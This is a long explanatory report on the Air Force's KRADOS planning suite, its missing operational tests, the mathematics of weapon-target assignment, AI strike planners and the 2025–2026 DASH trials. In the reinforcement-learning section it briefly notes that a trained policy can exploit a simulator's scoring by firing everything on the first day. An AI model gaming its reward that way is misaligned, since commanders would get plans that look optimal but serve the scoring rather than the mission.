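These early tools were separate programs, each made for a narrow problem in one theater. Planners at Al Udeid could plan tanker missions in Jigsaw and strikes in Slapshot, but they still depended on TBMCS for the air tasking order itself. The Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS) combined the existing tools with several new ones. Kessel Run designed it to cover the center's whole planning and execution process (Kessel Run, 2021).

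Carahsoft's *Kessel Run*, a software reseller's page, lists nine applications in the suite: Skyhook, Slapshot, Jigsaw, Mai Tai, Triton, KRID, Spacer, Rebel Alliance and Direct. Public descriptions explain four of them. Slapshot builds the attack plan, Jigsaw plans the tankers, Mai Tai shows commanders which forces are available, and Triton produces the order. AFCENT also lists airspace planning among the suite's functions, which Spacer probably handles. Raven and Chainsaw are not on Carahsoft's list under those names, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center* includes targeting options among the things KRADOS brings together.

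All nine applications read from and write to a common data layer, a shared store of information. Colonel Frederick Coleman, who commanded the 609th in 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that KRADOS could connect the range and weapons of F-15 fighters, held in one application, with the availability of KC-135 tankers, held in another. In the bridge strike, the planner who assigns the two F-15Es would no longer have to tell the tanker planner separately, because the tanker planner's screen would draw on the same mission record.

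A shared record should help most with changes. If the land commander wants the bridge struck half an hour later, a planner using separate programs has to change the time in each one. With common data, one correction can reach all of them. Finding another tanker is harder, if the first will have left by then. Published accounts of KRADOS do not describe it proposing such fixes to the plan.

The suite runs in the cloud, on a mixture of commercial and government servers, and planners open it like a website. TBMCS ran on computers inside the building at Al Udeid, and according to Coleman, one misplaced comma could crash the system. The Air Force valued the cloud mostly because it let staff work outside that building. Coleman imagined a team in Qatar planning until mid-afternoon, then passing the work to a base in South Carolina and later to one in Virginia. An attack on the headquarters would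 no longer stop the air tasking order. Allies at Al Udeid could not yet share the system in 2021, and Kessel Run had no date for a coalition version.

Triton consolidates information from the other applications to create the air tasking order, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kessel Run looks to scale multi-domain ops software suite* (2023). This is the production stage of the cycle. During the Gulf War, the team in Riyadh did this work from a handwritten plan and fell hours behind on the third day. Triton can start from missions and tankers that are already in the data. Planners have already decided which aircraft attacks which target by the time Triton produces the order.

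### From trial version to daily use at Al Udeid

KRADOS reached Al Udeid in stages, which accounts often conflate. The center asked for the software early and received a trial version in December 2020, which the staff used alongside TBMCS. Programmers worked on site to fix problems.

In April 2021, Kessel Run and Air Combat Command, the headquarters that sets requirements for the centers, declared the suite a minimum viable product. Under Pentagon rules, this is an early working version released to users for evaluation and feedback. Colonel Timothy Hofman, who handled those requirements, welcomed the progress but said the program still had "a long road ahead".

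The 609th first used KRADOS for real operations in May 2021, to plan and carry out the master air attack plan, as Captain Carrie Volpe reported for AFCENT in *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally*. The center had not yet produced a complete air tasking order with the new software, although some headlines announced that it was now generating its order in the cloud. KRADOS was also not the system of record, the one the Air Force officially relied on. Coleman said the center was accepting some risk and expected the suite to be fully operational in about a year.

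Kessel Run replaced TBMCS at the center on November 20, 2022, after 18 months of work. Staff then for the first time built and carried out air tasking orders and airspace control orders without TBMCS or the attack plan toolkit.

The most widely repeated claim about the suite, made after the changeover, is that planners could complete certain steps in two or three hours that had taken eight with TBMCS. The figures appear in GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run's New Software*, based on an interview with Colonel Richard Lopez, who led Kessel Run. Lopez credited the whole suite rather than any single application.

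The article does not identify the steps, who timed them, or how many missions were in the orders compared, and it leaves unclear whether the hours are elapsed time or total labor. The size of the order matters a great deal, because a quiet day's order takes less work with any software. The numbers also match the 2018 account of Jigsaw alone, in which tanker planning fell from eight hours to two or three. Someone may have applied that tanker result to the whole suite. Lopez's remark makes this less likely, but nobody outside the program can rule it out without a published measurement. The figure is best treated as a manager's estimate for part of the process. It does not show that the center could make an order in a quarter of the time, and the 72-hour cycle did not change.

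The software could also handle only a limited number of missions a day. Steven Wert, the official responsible for the Air Force's digital programs, told reporters in 2023 that Kessel Run had not promised that the first operational release could handle a thousand. "It's more like a couple hundred," he said. That was enough for the Middle East in 2022, but a major war would need far more. The order for the first day of the Gulf War had 2,759 sorties, and although one mission can include several sorties, the gap is still wide.

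### What independent testers found

The claims so far come from people who built or bought the software, or commanded the center that used it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, exists to check such claims. It judges whether a system does its job in realistic conditions (effectiveness), whether people can learn, run and maintain it (suitability), and whether it can withstand attack (survivability). It bases these judgments on operational tests, in which ordinary users do realistic work under a plan DOT&E has approved.

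DOT&E's fiscal 2024 review of the program, *Air Operations Center*, found that the Air Force had never conducted a dedicated operational test of any part of Block 20. The office had too little data to judge whether the software was effective or suitable. Block 20 also lacked an approved test strategy, which Pentagon policy required before the program entered its execution phase in October 2021.

Air Force testers observed two usability assessments that the program office ran at an operational center, and they watched planners use Block 20 during a major exercise. DOT&E did not count these as operational tests because they were not designed to produce the data needed to judge the software.

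The Air Force wanted to delay formal testing until Block 20 was mature enough to run a center in any kind of conflict. Waiting had some merit, because Kessel Run releases software in pieces and revises it after hearing from users, so a formal test might cover a version that has already changed. But waiting suits a prototype better than a system in daily use, and by then the 609th had been planning real missions with KRADOS for nearly two years. As a compromise, DOT&E proposed testing once a year at a center that had both the old and new software, and observing frequently between tests.

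DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the office approved a test strategy in September 2025, almost four years after the rules required one. In May 2025, DOT&E had also raised concerns about Block 20's risks in an early fielding report, a document for systems that reach users before testing is complete. The Air Force held no operational test of Block 20 in fiscal 2025, and it moved the planned start from late 2025 to the first three months of 2026 because the system was not mature enough. DOT&E again had too little data to comment on effectiveness or suitability.

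Missing data is a common problem in the Pentagon. DOT&E published 28 system evaluations that year, and in ten of them it lacked the data for at least one of its three judgments. Block 20 is unusual because people depended on the software for so long while the data was missing.

Tests of the older system show that a tool can do its job and still be too hard to install or keep running. Such a gap can hide this problem, and praise from the tool's first users may not reveal it. The Air Force tested two updates to Increment 10.1 in fiscal 2025. The first test ran from October 2024 to April 2025 and needed extra work on installation at a center. The Air Force rated that update effective with limitations but not suitable, and rated the second both effective and suitable.

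Security is the most serious unknown. Testers probed Increment 10.1 for weaknesses at operating centers in October 2023, February 2024 and February 2025. Block 20 equipment was present each time, but the testers could not collect usable data on it. For 2025, DOT&E blamed operational constraints, decisions about system administration and inadequate support from the program office. Since fiscal 2022, it has also asked for an assessment of the route that new code takes from unclassified development computers to the centers, but the Air Force has not done one. A planning system that staff can open from several bases is harder to destroy with a missile but may give an intruder more ways in, and nobody has published evidence on which effect matters more.

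None of this shows that KRADOS works badly. The 609th chose to give up TBMCS and built its daily orders with KRADOS, which is good evidence that the software can support a few hundred missions a day with its developers nearby. It is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a large war, or at a center that had no part in designing it.

### How far the suite spread

Kessel Run planned to take KRADOS to the Pacific next, and in 2022 Lopez named the 613th center in Hawaii as the next major focus. The unit first had to scale the system for a major war and enable several centers to share one installation (multi-tenancy). In August 2023, officials would not say which center would come next or when.

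In February 2026, the Air Force had 21 air operations centers. Increment 10.1 was still the fielded version, though KRADOS had begun to reach centers beyond the 609th. DOT&E also described Block 20 software as present at numerous sites, but the 609th is the only center identified in these accounts as having given up TBMCS. KRADOS was therefore probably the main planning system at one center and an addition to older software at some others. By then, Kessel Run had also begun planning a next-generation program.

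For the other centers, the Air Force chose C2Core Air as an interim system until Block 20 was ready. The suite, made by the contractor Parsons, performs many of a center's main functions. The service planned to test it as part of Increment 10.1 in early 2026 and to deploy it at all centers before the end of September. Parsons' *Resilient, AI-Enabled Air Force Command And Control* traces C2Core Air back to the Master Air Attack Plan Toolkit, the drag-and-drop tool that the company delivered for the centers' standard software in 2004 and that KRADOS later replaced in Qatar.

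### What planners still decided

Kessel Run's applications automated the copying, arithmetic, checking and assembly that had filled most of the working day. Planners still chose which aircraft would attack which target, and commanders still decided which risks were worth taking.

The unit's leaders described the goal differently. In Breaking Defense's *New Kessel Run Software For Speedy Targeting Gets ACC OK*, Hannah Hunt, then its chief of staff, spoke of a tasking order that would adapt continuously and of weaning the centers off their reliance on "physical humans" and fixed buildings. Coleman, who was accountable for the results, was more cautious. He dismissed the idea that one person could someday make an air tasking order alone in a Starbucks. He said a center would still need a team of experts to advise the commander, who would make the decision.

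Smaller teams change how people exercise that judgment. Six planners around a whiteboard were slow, but each could see what the others were doing and object. One planner at a touch screen has fewer colleagues to catch a poor choice, and the program flags only the mistakes its developers wrote checks for. It will flag a tanker that runs out of fuel, but not escorts that would have been more useful on another mission.

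Jigsaw's auto-planning feature is the one clear case in which Kessel Run set out to have software make planning choices. It covered only tankers, whose schedule follows from decisions planners have already made about the strikes. Planning the strikes is harder because the software must also compare the value of different targets.

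## How software can compose a strike plan

To compose a master air attack plan (MAAP), software must score plans and search among those that aircraft could fly. Operations researchers have worked on a simplified version of this task, the weapon-target assignment problem, since the 1950s.

### The textbook problem

A planner has a list of targets, each with a value, and a limited stock of weapons. Each type of weapon has a known chance of destroying each target. The planner chooses how many of each type to send at each target so that as little value as possible survives, on average:

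minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here j numbers the targets and i the weapon types. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys it, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the weapon fails. The planner controls only xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type i sent at target j. It must be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the stock. Π means "multiply over all weapon types", and the product is the probability that the target survives everything sent at it, if the weapons succeed or fail independently. Σ means "add over all targets". *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) uses the same formula with different letters.

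In an invented example, two targets are worth 10 and 6, and three identical weapons each have a 0.6 probability of destroying their target. With two weapons assigned to it, the first target survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so its expected surviving value is 10 × 0.16, or 1.6.

| Weapons on first target | Weapons on second target | Value left in first | Value left in second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
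| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 6.0 | 6.64 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 10.38 |

The best plan sends two weapons at the first target and one at the second, because each extra weapon on the same target achieves less than the one before. Against the first target, the first weapon removes 6 points of expected value, the second 2.4 and the third 0.96. The first weapon against the second target, which is worth less, removes 3.6 points, so it is a better use of a weapon than a second shot at the first target.

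Norkin also adds two features a real planner would want. The first is a penalty, in points, for each weapon used. In the example, the third weapon removes 2.4 points, so if the penalty is higher than that, the best plan saves the weapon for another day. The second is a limit on the chance that a particular target survives. If the commander accepts no more than a 20 percent chance for the second target, that target needs two weapons, and the best split becomes one weapon for the first target and two for the second.

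### Why large cases are hard

When weapons are identical, a planner can assign them one at a time, always to the target where the next one removes the most value. This shortcut can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose two targets are worth 10 points each. Weapon A has a 90 percent chance of destroying the first and an 80 percent chance of destroying the second, while weapon B has an 80 percent chance against the first and only 10 percent against the second. The shortcut assigns A to the first target, after which B can remove at most 1 more point, so 10 points survive on average. Assigning A to the second target and B to the first leaves only 4.

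The software therefore has to compare whole plans, and their number grows very quickly. Twenty different weapons, each assignable to any of 20 targets, allow about 10²⁶ plans. The problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) reports that no earlier exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. The paper's own methods found the best plan for moderately large cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for 200 of each within a few seconds.

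Pairing weapons with targets is hard in the worst case, but everyday cases can still be manageable. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) uses a method that adds candidate pairings only as they become useful and discards whole families of plans that cannot beat the best one found. The main obstacle is now the rest of the attack plan.

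### What fuel, timing and airspace do to the plan

Suppose that each sortie in the first example carries one weapon, and that fuel allows only one sortie to the first target. The 2 and 1 split is now impossible, and the best plan is 1 and 2, which leaves 4.96. The lesser target now gets two of the three weapons, although the targets' values and the weapons' effectiveness haven't changed. Enough fuel for a second sortie to the first target would improve the result by 0.96, so if another tanker could make possible a strike elsewhere worth 3 points, the planner should send it there.

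Missions that share support can't be timed independently. In the bridge strike described earlier, an aircraft jams the enemy radar from 02:00 to 02:25. A second target behind the same missile battery is much safer to attack during those 25 minutes than after them, so the planner has to choose the two strike times together. Shared airspace links missions in a similar way. If each of 100 missions could use any of four tankers and any of 12 times, each would have 48 versions, and the number of possible schedules would have 169 digits, even without counting the choice of weapons.

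The value of destroying one target can also depend on whether another is destroyed. Destroying one of two railway bridges achieves little if trains can use the other, yet the textbook formula counts the bridge's full value. Norkin's alternative maximizes the chance of destroying every target. In the first example, this makes the 2 and 1 split and the 1 and 2 split equally good, at 50.4 percent, because the values of 10 and 6 no longer count. The choice of what to maximize can therefore matter as much as how well the software searches.

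### Mathematical optimization

In mathematical optimization, a person writes every requirement as an equation or a limit and gives them all to a solver. Solvers work best when quantities are only added, but the assignment formula multiplies them. Norkin takes logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition, then replaces the remaining curve with as many short straight segments as the desired accuracy requires. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

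A solver that runs to the end returns a plan that meets every written limit and a proof that no other plan scores better. If a planner stops it early, it can usually report how far the current plan might be from the best. If no plan meets all the limits, the solver can prove that too, so the staff know they need another tanker or fewer targets. The other approaches don't provide these guarantees.

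The proof that a plan is optimal holds only for the data and rules entered into the solver. If the database overstates a tanker's fuel by 10,000 pounds, the solver will produce an optimal plan that nobody can fly. Optimal plans also tend to leave little slack. Unused fuel does not raise a plan's score, so the solver may leave none in the tanker unless a planner has asked for a reserve. One late takeoff can then disrupt several missions.

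Simpler methods give up some realism or certainty for speed. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) compares several for air defense, where interceptors take the place of strike weapons. The Hungarian algorithm quickly finds the best one-to-one pairing, but only if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each pair, so it leaves out shared fuel and any effect of one engagement on another. Mixed-integer programs can include such links, but computing time rises steeply with the size of the problem. In auction methods, each interceptor bids for targets and exchanges messages with its neighbors. This still works when communications are poor, but may not find the best assignment.

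### Reinforcement learning in simulators

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by practice instead of relying on a written model. It fights a simulated battle many times, receives points for good outcomes and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. It can learn to deal with an enemy who reacts, which a formula with fixed probabilities does not account for. After training, it responds almost immediately.

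A policy trained by reinforcement learning comes with no proof about any particular plan. Its developers can report only how well it did on average in the battles they simulated. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such policies are often tied closely to the simulator that produced them and may do badly when the weapons, aircraft or deployments change. Retraining takes a lot of simulation. According to *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a reinforcement learning program needed 112,000 simulated fights for one ground battle. The program can also learn to exploit the scoring. If a simulator awards points for targets destroyed and takes none away for empty magazines, a policy that fires everything on the first day will score very well.

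The German Air Force has tried a trained AI planner in a headquarters exercise. It led a NATO study, begun in late 2017, of what AI could do for air planning. In a 2019 exercise, the team found that large strike packages of mixed aircraft gave human planners their heaviest workload. It then had an agent built for that task and trained it on thousands of scenarios. *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2* (Meeuwissen, 2025) describes the trial but does not name the learning method, so reinforcement learning is likely but unconfirmed.

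At the exercise Kalkar Sky in February 2022, the commander received the agent's proposals alongside those of human planners who had worked from the same data. The agent could produce a limited air plan within 30 seconds, and the staff could get several by changing its settings. Meeuwissen calls the trial a success but does not score the plans or say how often the commander preferred one of the agent's. In this very small test, the agent attacked only known targets, with no night operations or weather limits, and the team could not evaluate refueling or defensive fighters in detail. The 30 seconds also did not cover timings, schedules or the links between missions. Human planners would still have had to add these, and the links are what make a full attack plan hard.

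### Language models with a checker

A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can work from a commander's guidance in ordinary words, without anyone writing a formula or retraining it for each new battle. However, it may produce a fluent plan that is impossible to carry out. Huang and colleagues list conflicting actions, use of more ammunition than the force has, and maneuvers that the aircraft cannot perform as typical faults. Designers therefore often pair the model with conventional software that tests each proposal and sends back those that fail for repair. The only guarantee is that the final plan follows the rules in that checker. A checker that tests only fuel and timing will pass a plan that meets those limits but wastes the best aircraft on a minor target.

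An early example, COA-GPT from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to write courses of action, or proposed ways of carrying out a mission. Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, on a ground battle in which a force had to cross a river and take an objective. The model received the mission, the terrain, a list of units and short extracts from Army doctrine, and returned one command for each friendly unit. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system, ran each plan ten times, and compared the scores with those of reinforcement learning programs and of a human expert who played 15 games.

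COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the learning programs when it used text alone and had no human help. After human comments, its best version came within 3.4 percent of the expert's average. The comments were the same prepared instructions in every run, such as an order for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation, so some of the improvement came from people who already knew the scenario. The enemy mostly held fixed positions. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because it gave its orders only once, at the start, while the expert and the learning programs could adjust throughout the battle. The models of that period are long out of date, and the experiment is now useful mainly for its design.

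Autenrieb and Ostermann, at the German Aerospace Center, used a language model to assign interceptors to targets. Their simulation had ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three sites to protect. At intervals, a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, received the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and site priorities and returned a list of pairings within one or two seconds. Other software checked the list and switched to a conventional solver after repeated errors. The interceptors hit all ten targets before any reached a protected site.

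Conventional methods did about equally well, which the paper presents as support for the language model. The test was too easy to show much. In the published procedure, the Hungarian algorithm makes the opening assignment, and the model is then prompted to keep the previous pairings unless a change is clearly better. The targets did not maneuver, so a program that returned the list it had received would probably have done as well. The Hungarian algorithm can also find a provably optimal solution to a ten-by-ten case in far less than a second.

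IFPV, developed by Huang and colleagues at Zhengzhou University, produces something closer to a strike plan. It divides the work among several agents, which are programs built on AI models. One proposes routes for bombers and fighters. Another estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration. A planner then assigns actions and times to every aircraft, and a rule-based validator checks the plan and sends back any violations to be fixed. A simulator runs the finished plan against air defenses around a command center.

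The multi-agent system succeeded in 86 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent for a single language model that writes the whole plan in one step. This is a gain of 14 percentage points, or 19.4 percent in relative terms. Average aircraft losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33. Removing the route-finding agent cut success to 65 percent, worse than the single model, so having more agents was not enough to improve the plans.

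That comparison used a fixed opponent. IFPV's planner succeeded in 61 percent of runs against an opponent that predicted the bombers' movements and adapted its defenses, compared with 49 percent for the next best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone. The choice of opponent can change the score more than the choice of planner. In the easier scenario, Gemini's plans succeeded every time against an opponent run by another language model, 59 percent of the time against the fixed opponent and 48 percent against the adaptive one. All of these tests used a flat map and simulated fights of at most 20 seconds, without the tankers and shared airspace of a real air campaign.

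Huang and colleagues also tested whether human experts and a language model could recognize a good plan without simulating it. Both ranked seven plans, and the rankings were compared with simulation results. The experts' order matched the simulation's except that they swapped the top two. The language model picked the best plan but ranked fourth a plan that came sixth in simulation, with severe losses. Seven plans is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to be wary of using one language model as the only judge of another's plan.

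MIT Lincoln Laboratory used a similar division of labor to plan a single drone's flight path in its ASCEND project. A manager agent ran the team, a researcher agent searched reference material, and a planner agent drew the route. In the test, they planned a flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, seven miles along the river and back. The agents found a direct route that avoided the no-fly zones and kept to the altitude limits. Daniel Stabile, who worked on the project, could not get a small, cheap model to do the task and had to pay for a larger one. In October 2025 the team moved the work to a program sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration. The laboratory's account includes no success rate over repeated trials and no comparison with an ordinary route planner. The task also left out the main difficulty of a MAAP, which is that aircraft compete for fuel and airspace.

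These experiments provide little evidence of how the software would compare with a working planning staff. The Air Force's DASH trials made that comparison directly (Breaking Defense, 2026).

### The four-hour attack plan

In December 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory set out to compose a whole MAAP by computer. Its notice, *Fight Tonight* (2021), invited companies to combine AI planning with interactive gaming and offered about $99 million in total. The goal was to cut the time needed from 36 hours or more to four, according to Air Force Magazine's *AFRL’s ‘Fight Tonight’ to Prototype AI and Gaming Tech for Attack Planning*. The notice also called for changes to a plan within minutes, Defense Daily reported, much as DARPA's JAGUAR program had in 2003.

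Lieutenant Colonel Sean Carlson, the program manager, was as interested in giving commanders more options as in speed, and wanted them to have hundreds instead of two or three. Planning takes so long that a staff has to commit early to one option, and the situation may have changed by the time the plan is ready. Jeffrey Hudack, the technical director, thought AI was suited to known quantities such as fuel, weapon matching and aircraft numbers. He expected people to remain better at political considerations that a machine cannot assess. Because nobody can choose among hundreds of plans using spreadsheets, the gaming technology was meant to help people explore the options.

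Under the program, the contractor RTX BBN built a prototype called APEX GEAR. *AFRL picks up the pace of combat planning* (Montalbano, 2025) reported that the laboratory was testing it and that it was already speeding up decisions. In a December 2025 video, *APEX GEAR* (Law, 2025), the laboratory said the prototype generates several attack plan options in minutes. These descriptions come from the prototype's sponsor and do not establish that a staff can finish a theater-wide MAAP in four hours. *$33.7M Contract to RTX BBN Supports Cutting-Edge Scenario Planning for Air Operations* (EnvZone, 2025) reported that a follow-on contract worth $33.7 million pays for connecting the prototype to outside systems and running full-scale scenarios, with completion due in October 2027. The laboratory originally planned to include thousands of targets and a coalition force in that stage.

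In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design for the South Korean military. They note that secrecy leaves few published tests of complete systems in this field.

### Who sets the values and the acceptable risk

A commander cannot study hundreds of plans, so software that generates them also has to sort them. To do this, it needs numerical values for each target's worth and the acceptable risk. Nobody in the usual process supplies these values, although weaponeers in an operations center already estimate the probability that a weapon will succeed.

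The closest existing product is the ranked target list that the joint force commander or a targeting board approves, but approving a ranking does not settle how much more one target is worth than another. In the first example, the targets were worth 10 and 6, and the best plan put two weapons on the first and one on the second. If they are worth 10 and 1.5, the ranking is the same, but the best plan puts all three weapons on the first target, which leaves 2.14 points instead of the 2.2 left by the earlier split. If the software needs these relative values, a planner will have to invent them, or a programmer will already have done so by choosing a default scale.

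The experiments show how easily such choices are mistaken for technical settings. In COA-GPT's battle, destroying an enemy unit earned 10 points and losing a friendly one took away 10, so trading one for one left the score unchanged. A system that lost more of its own troops than its rivals did could still score close to the expert. A commander accountable for those troops might have set the penalty at 30, which could have changed the comparison.

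Language models make the weights harder to find. Autenrieb and Ostermann see an advantage in not having to fix in advance how much distance, speed and priority should count. People still supplied the threat levels and the priorities of the protected sites, but the model balanced them in a way that nobody wrote down. An officer who disagrees with a weight in a formula can look it up and change it. A language model can explain its choice, but the explanation may not describe how it made that choice.

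The textbook formula has no term for civilians, so a planner who wants the software to account for risk to them must add it, either as a limit or as a penalty. Both are easy to program, but they implement very different orders. For the village 400 meters from the bridge, the planner could forbid certain directions of attack, and every plan from the solver would then comply. The planner could instead subtract points for expected harm to the village, but a valuable enough target would outweigh the penalty.

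The same applies to the crews. Even a limit of a 1 percent chance of losing each aircraft allows for 20 losses a day over 2,000 sorties. Today the air component commander can judge such risks for the day as a whole at the MAAP briefing. A solver needs the limit before it starts, when there is no plan to look at.

Commanders do not have to put an exact number on everything. In the first example, the 2 and 1 split is best as long as the first target is worth between 1 and 6.25 times as much as the second. Software could report such ranges and prompt the commander only for the judgments that would change the plan.

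## Trials of AI planners against people, 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the US Air Force ran a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas in which military personnel worked through simulated battles with and without AI tools. Most were called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The trials are the best public evidence on how planning software compares with people who do related work for a living. The Advanced Battle Management System team leads them as part of the service's effort to connect its sensors, weapons and headquarters. Companies write most of the tools, largely on the spot, and a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base enters a team of its own programmers.

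The people in the trials were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a mission, often from a radar plane or a ground control unit. They make quick decisions about a few aircraft at a time. The attack planners in an operations center work a day or two ahead and fit hundreds of missions together, so the two jobs overlap only partly.

### The Transformational Model

The trials take their tasks from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists the information each requires. The model is a specification for writing and testing software, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described it as an AI. Colonel Jonathan Zall and other officers developed it because they thought companies were automating flawed or outdated ways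 of working. Officials warned in FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* that such automation might lead commanders to make the same bad decisions faster.

The model has four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. The trials have concentrated on battle management, which accounts for 13 of the model's 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Writing an air tasking order probably belongs mostly to battle planning.

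The task in the best-known trial was generating courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* described this as one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Some of the steps, such as coordinating with other units and improving the staff's understanding of the situation, continue throughout an operation, so the 13 are not quite a checklist. A tool that generates perfect courses of action would still leave the other 12 steps to people or other software.

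The table applies the four decisions in the trials to the invented bridge strike.

| Decision | Question | Answer for the bridge | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable? | Destroy it, not just watch it | DASH 1, April 2025 |
| Match effectors | Which available weapon system suits the action best? | Two F-15Es with guided bombs | DASH 2, July 2025 |
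| Generate battle courses of action | What support, routes and timings does the match need? | A jammer, two escorts, two tankers and a route home | DASH 3, September 2025 |
| Posture and sustain assets | How should the force keep its assets in place and ready? | Probably basing, fuel and bombs for the next mission | July 2026 |

The third decision, the closest to attack planning, starts from a weapon already matched to a target, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024). The planner then works out the supporting actions and builds a "web of events" that also accounts for where every participant ends up. The web can contain several routes to the same result, each with its own usefulness, cost and risk. The laboratory noted that people did almost all of this themselves, with software that only presented information.

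The laboratory first tried to automate this decision in a one-week sprint in September 2024, before the DASH series began. Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* reported promising results but gave no numbers.

### DASH 1: choosing an action

In April 2025, four companies and the squadron's programmers built tools to recommend actions in response to whatever appeared in a simulated battle. The actions included attack, rescue and resupply, and had to comply with the rules of engagement and fit the time available. American and Canadian battle managers first fought a battle with only their usual equipment, then a similar one with the tools.

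In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported for the Air Force that the average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. It therefore produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem, so most of the gain came from responding to more problems. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team, said the software's errors were on par with human errors.

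The sevenfold figure compares people using the tools with people working without them, which is closer to real use than a contest between software and people. But the battle managers had already fought one battle before they received the tools, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. If half of them had started with the tools, the trial could have separated the two effects. The Air Force did not publish the decision times, so the change could have been from seven minutes to one or from 70 seconds to ten.

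### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

In July 2025, six companies and the squadron's team wrote tools that ranked the weapon systems available to destroy a given target. The options included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, many of which were unfamiliar to the battle managers. A ranked list can remind people of options they might overlook. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said a reconnaissance task automatically brought a particular crewed aircraft to mind, although a satellite might do it without endangering a crew.

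Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters the best-known figures. People had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted these figures into a 400-fold difference in speed, based on 320 seconds per plan for people and 0.8 seconds for the software. Part of that ratio comes from the software's larger number of plans. The software produced its full set 120 times faster than people produced theirs.

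Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the team by then, gave much lower figures of 16 times the speed and 30 times as many solutions. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is close to Claude's rate. But people working at the human rate Claude gave would produce about 11 solutions in an hour, less than one five-hundredth as many. Those two tools may have produced far more solutions than the others, or the officials may have counted different things. Ohlund's 16-fold figure might include the time a person took to read the list and choose from it, which would be hard to do in eight seconds.

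The plans were also narrower in scope than the headlines suggested. The task was to match weapons to targets, and the tools mainly produced a ranked list. Claude called the plans courses of action, but a full course of action also needs tankers, escorts, routes and times.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the accuracy of the results as "on par with human performance", while Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be true, because people make mistakes too. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time. If people also got three in ten wrong, the tool would have matched them even though many of its plans would fail. The Air Force did not publish the corresponding figure for people. Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the tool's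 figure above 90 percent.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a faulty plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather. Such a mistake is easy to miss because the weapon is real, is within range and would work on a clear day. Claude attributed these errors to the two weeks allowed for development. He expected later versions to account for factors such as weather, but still thought a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

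Checking the plans removes much of the speed advantage. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, ten plans take ten minutes and eight seconds to generate and check, or about 61 seconds each. The advantage over the human rate then falls from 400-fold to about fivefold, assuming the human plans need no checking. At one minute each, checking 6,000 solutions would take 100 hours. Officers can use the tools' rankings to check only the top few, but the quality of the choice then depends on the ranking.

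Captain Steven Mohan said the AI tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a particular message, partly because the Air Force's data could be better organized. The companies struggled to convert data from different sources into a common format, a problem that had also hindered automatic replanning in operations centers.

### DASH 3: building a course of action

The September 2025 trial came closest to an attack planner's work. American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce courses of action with supporting aircraft, routes and timings. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to more obscure ones, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted.

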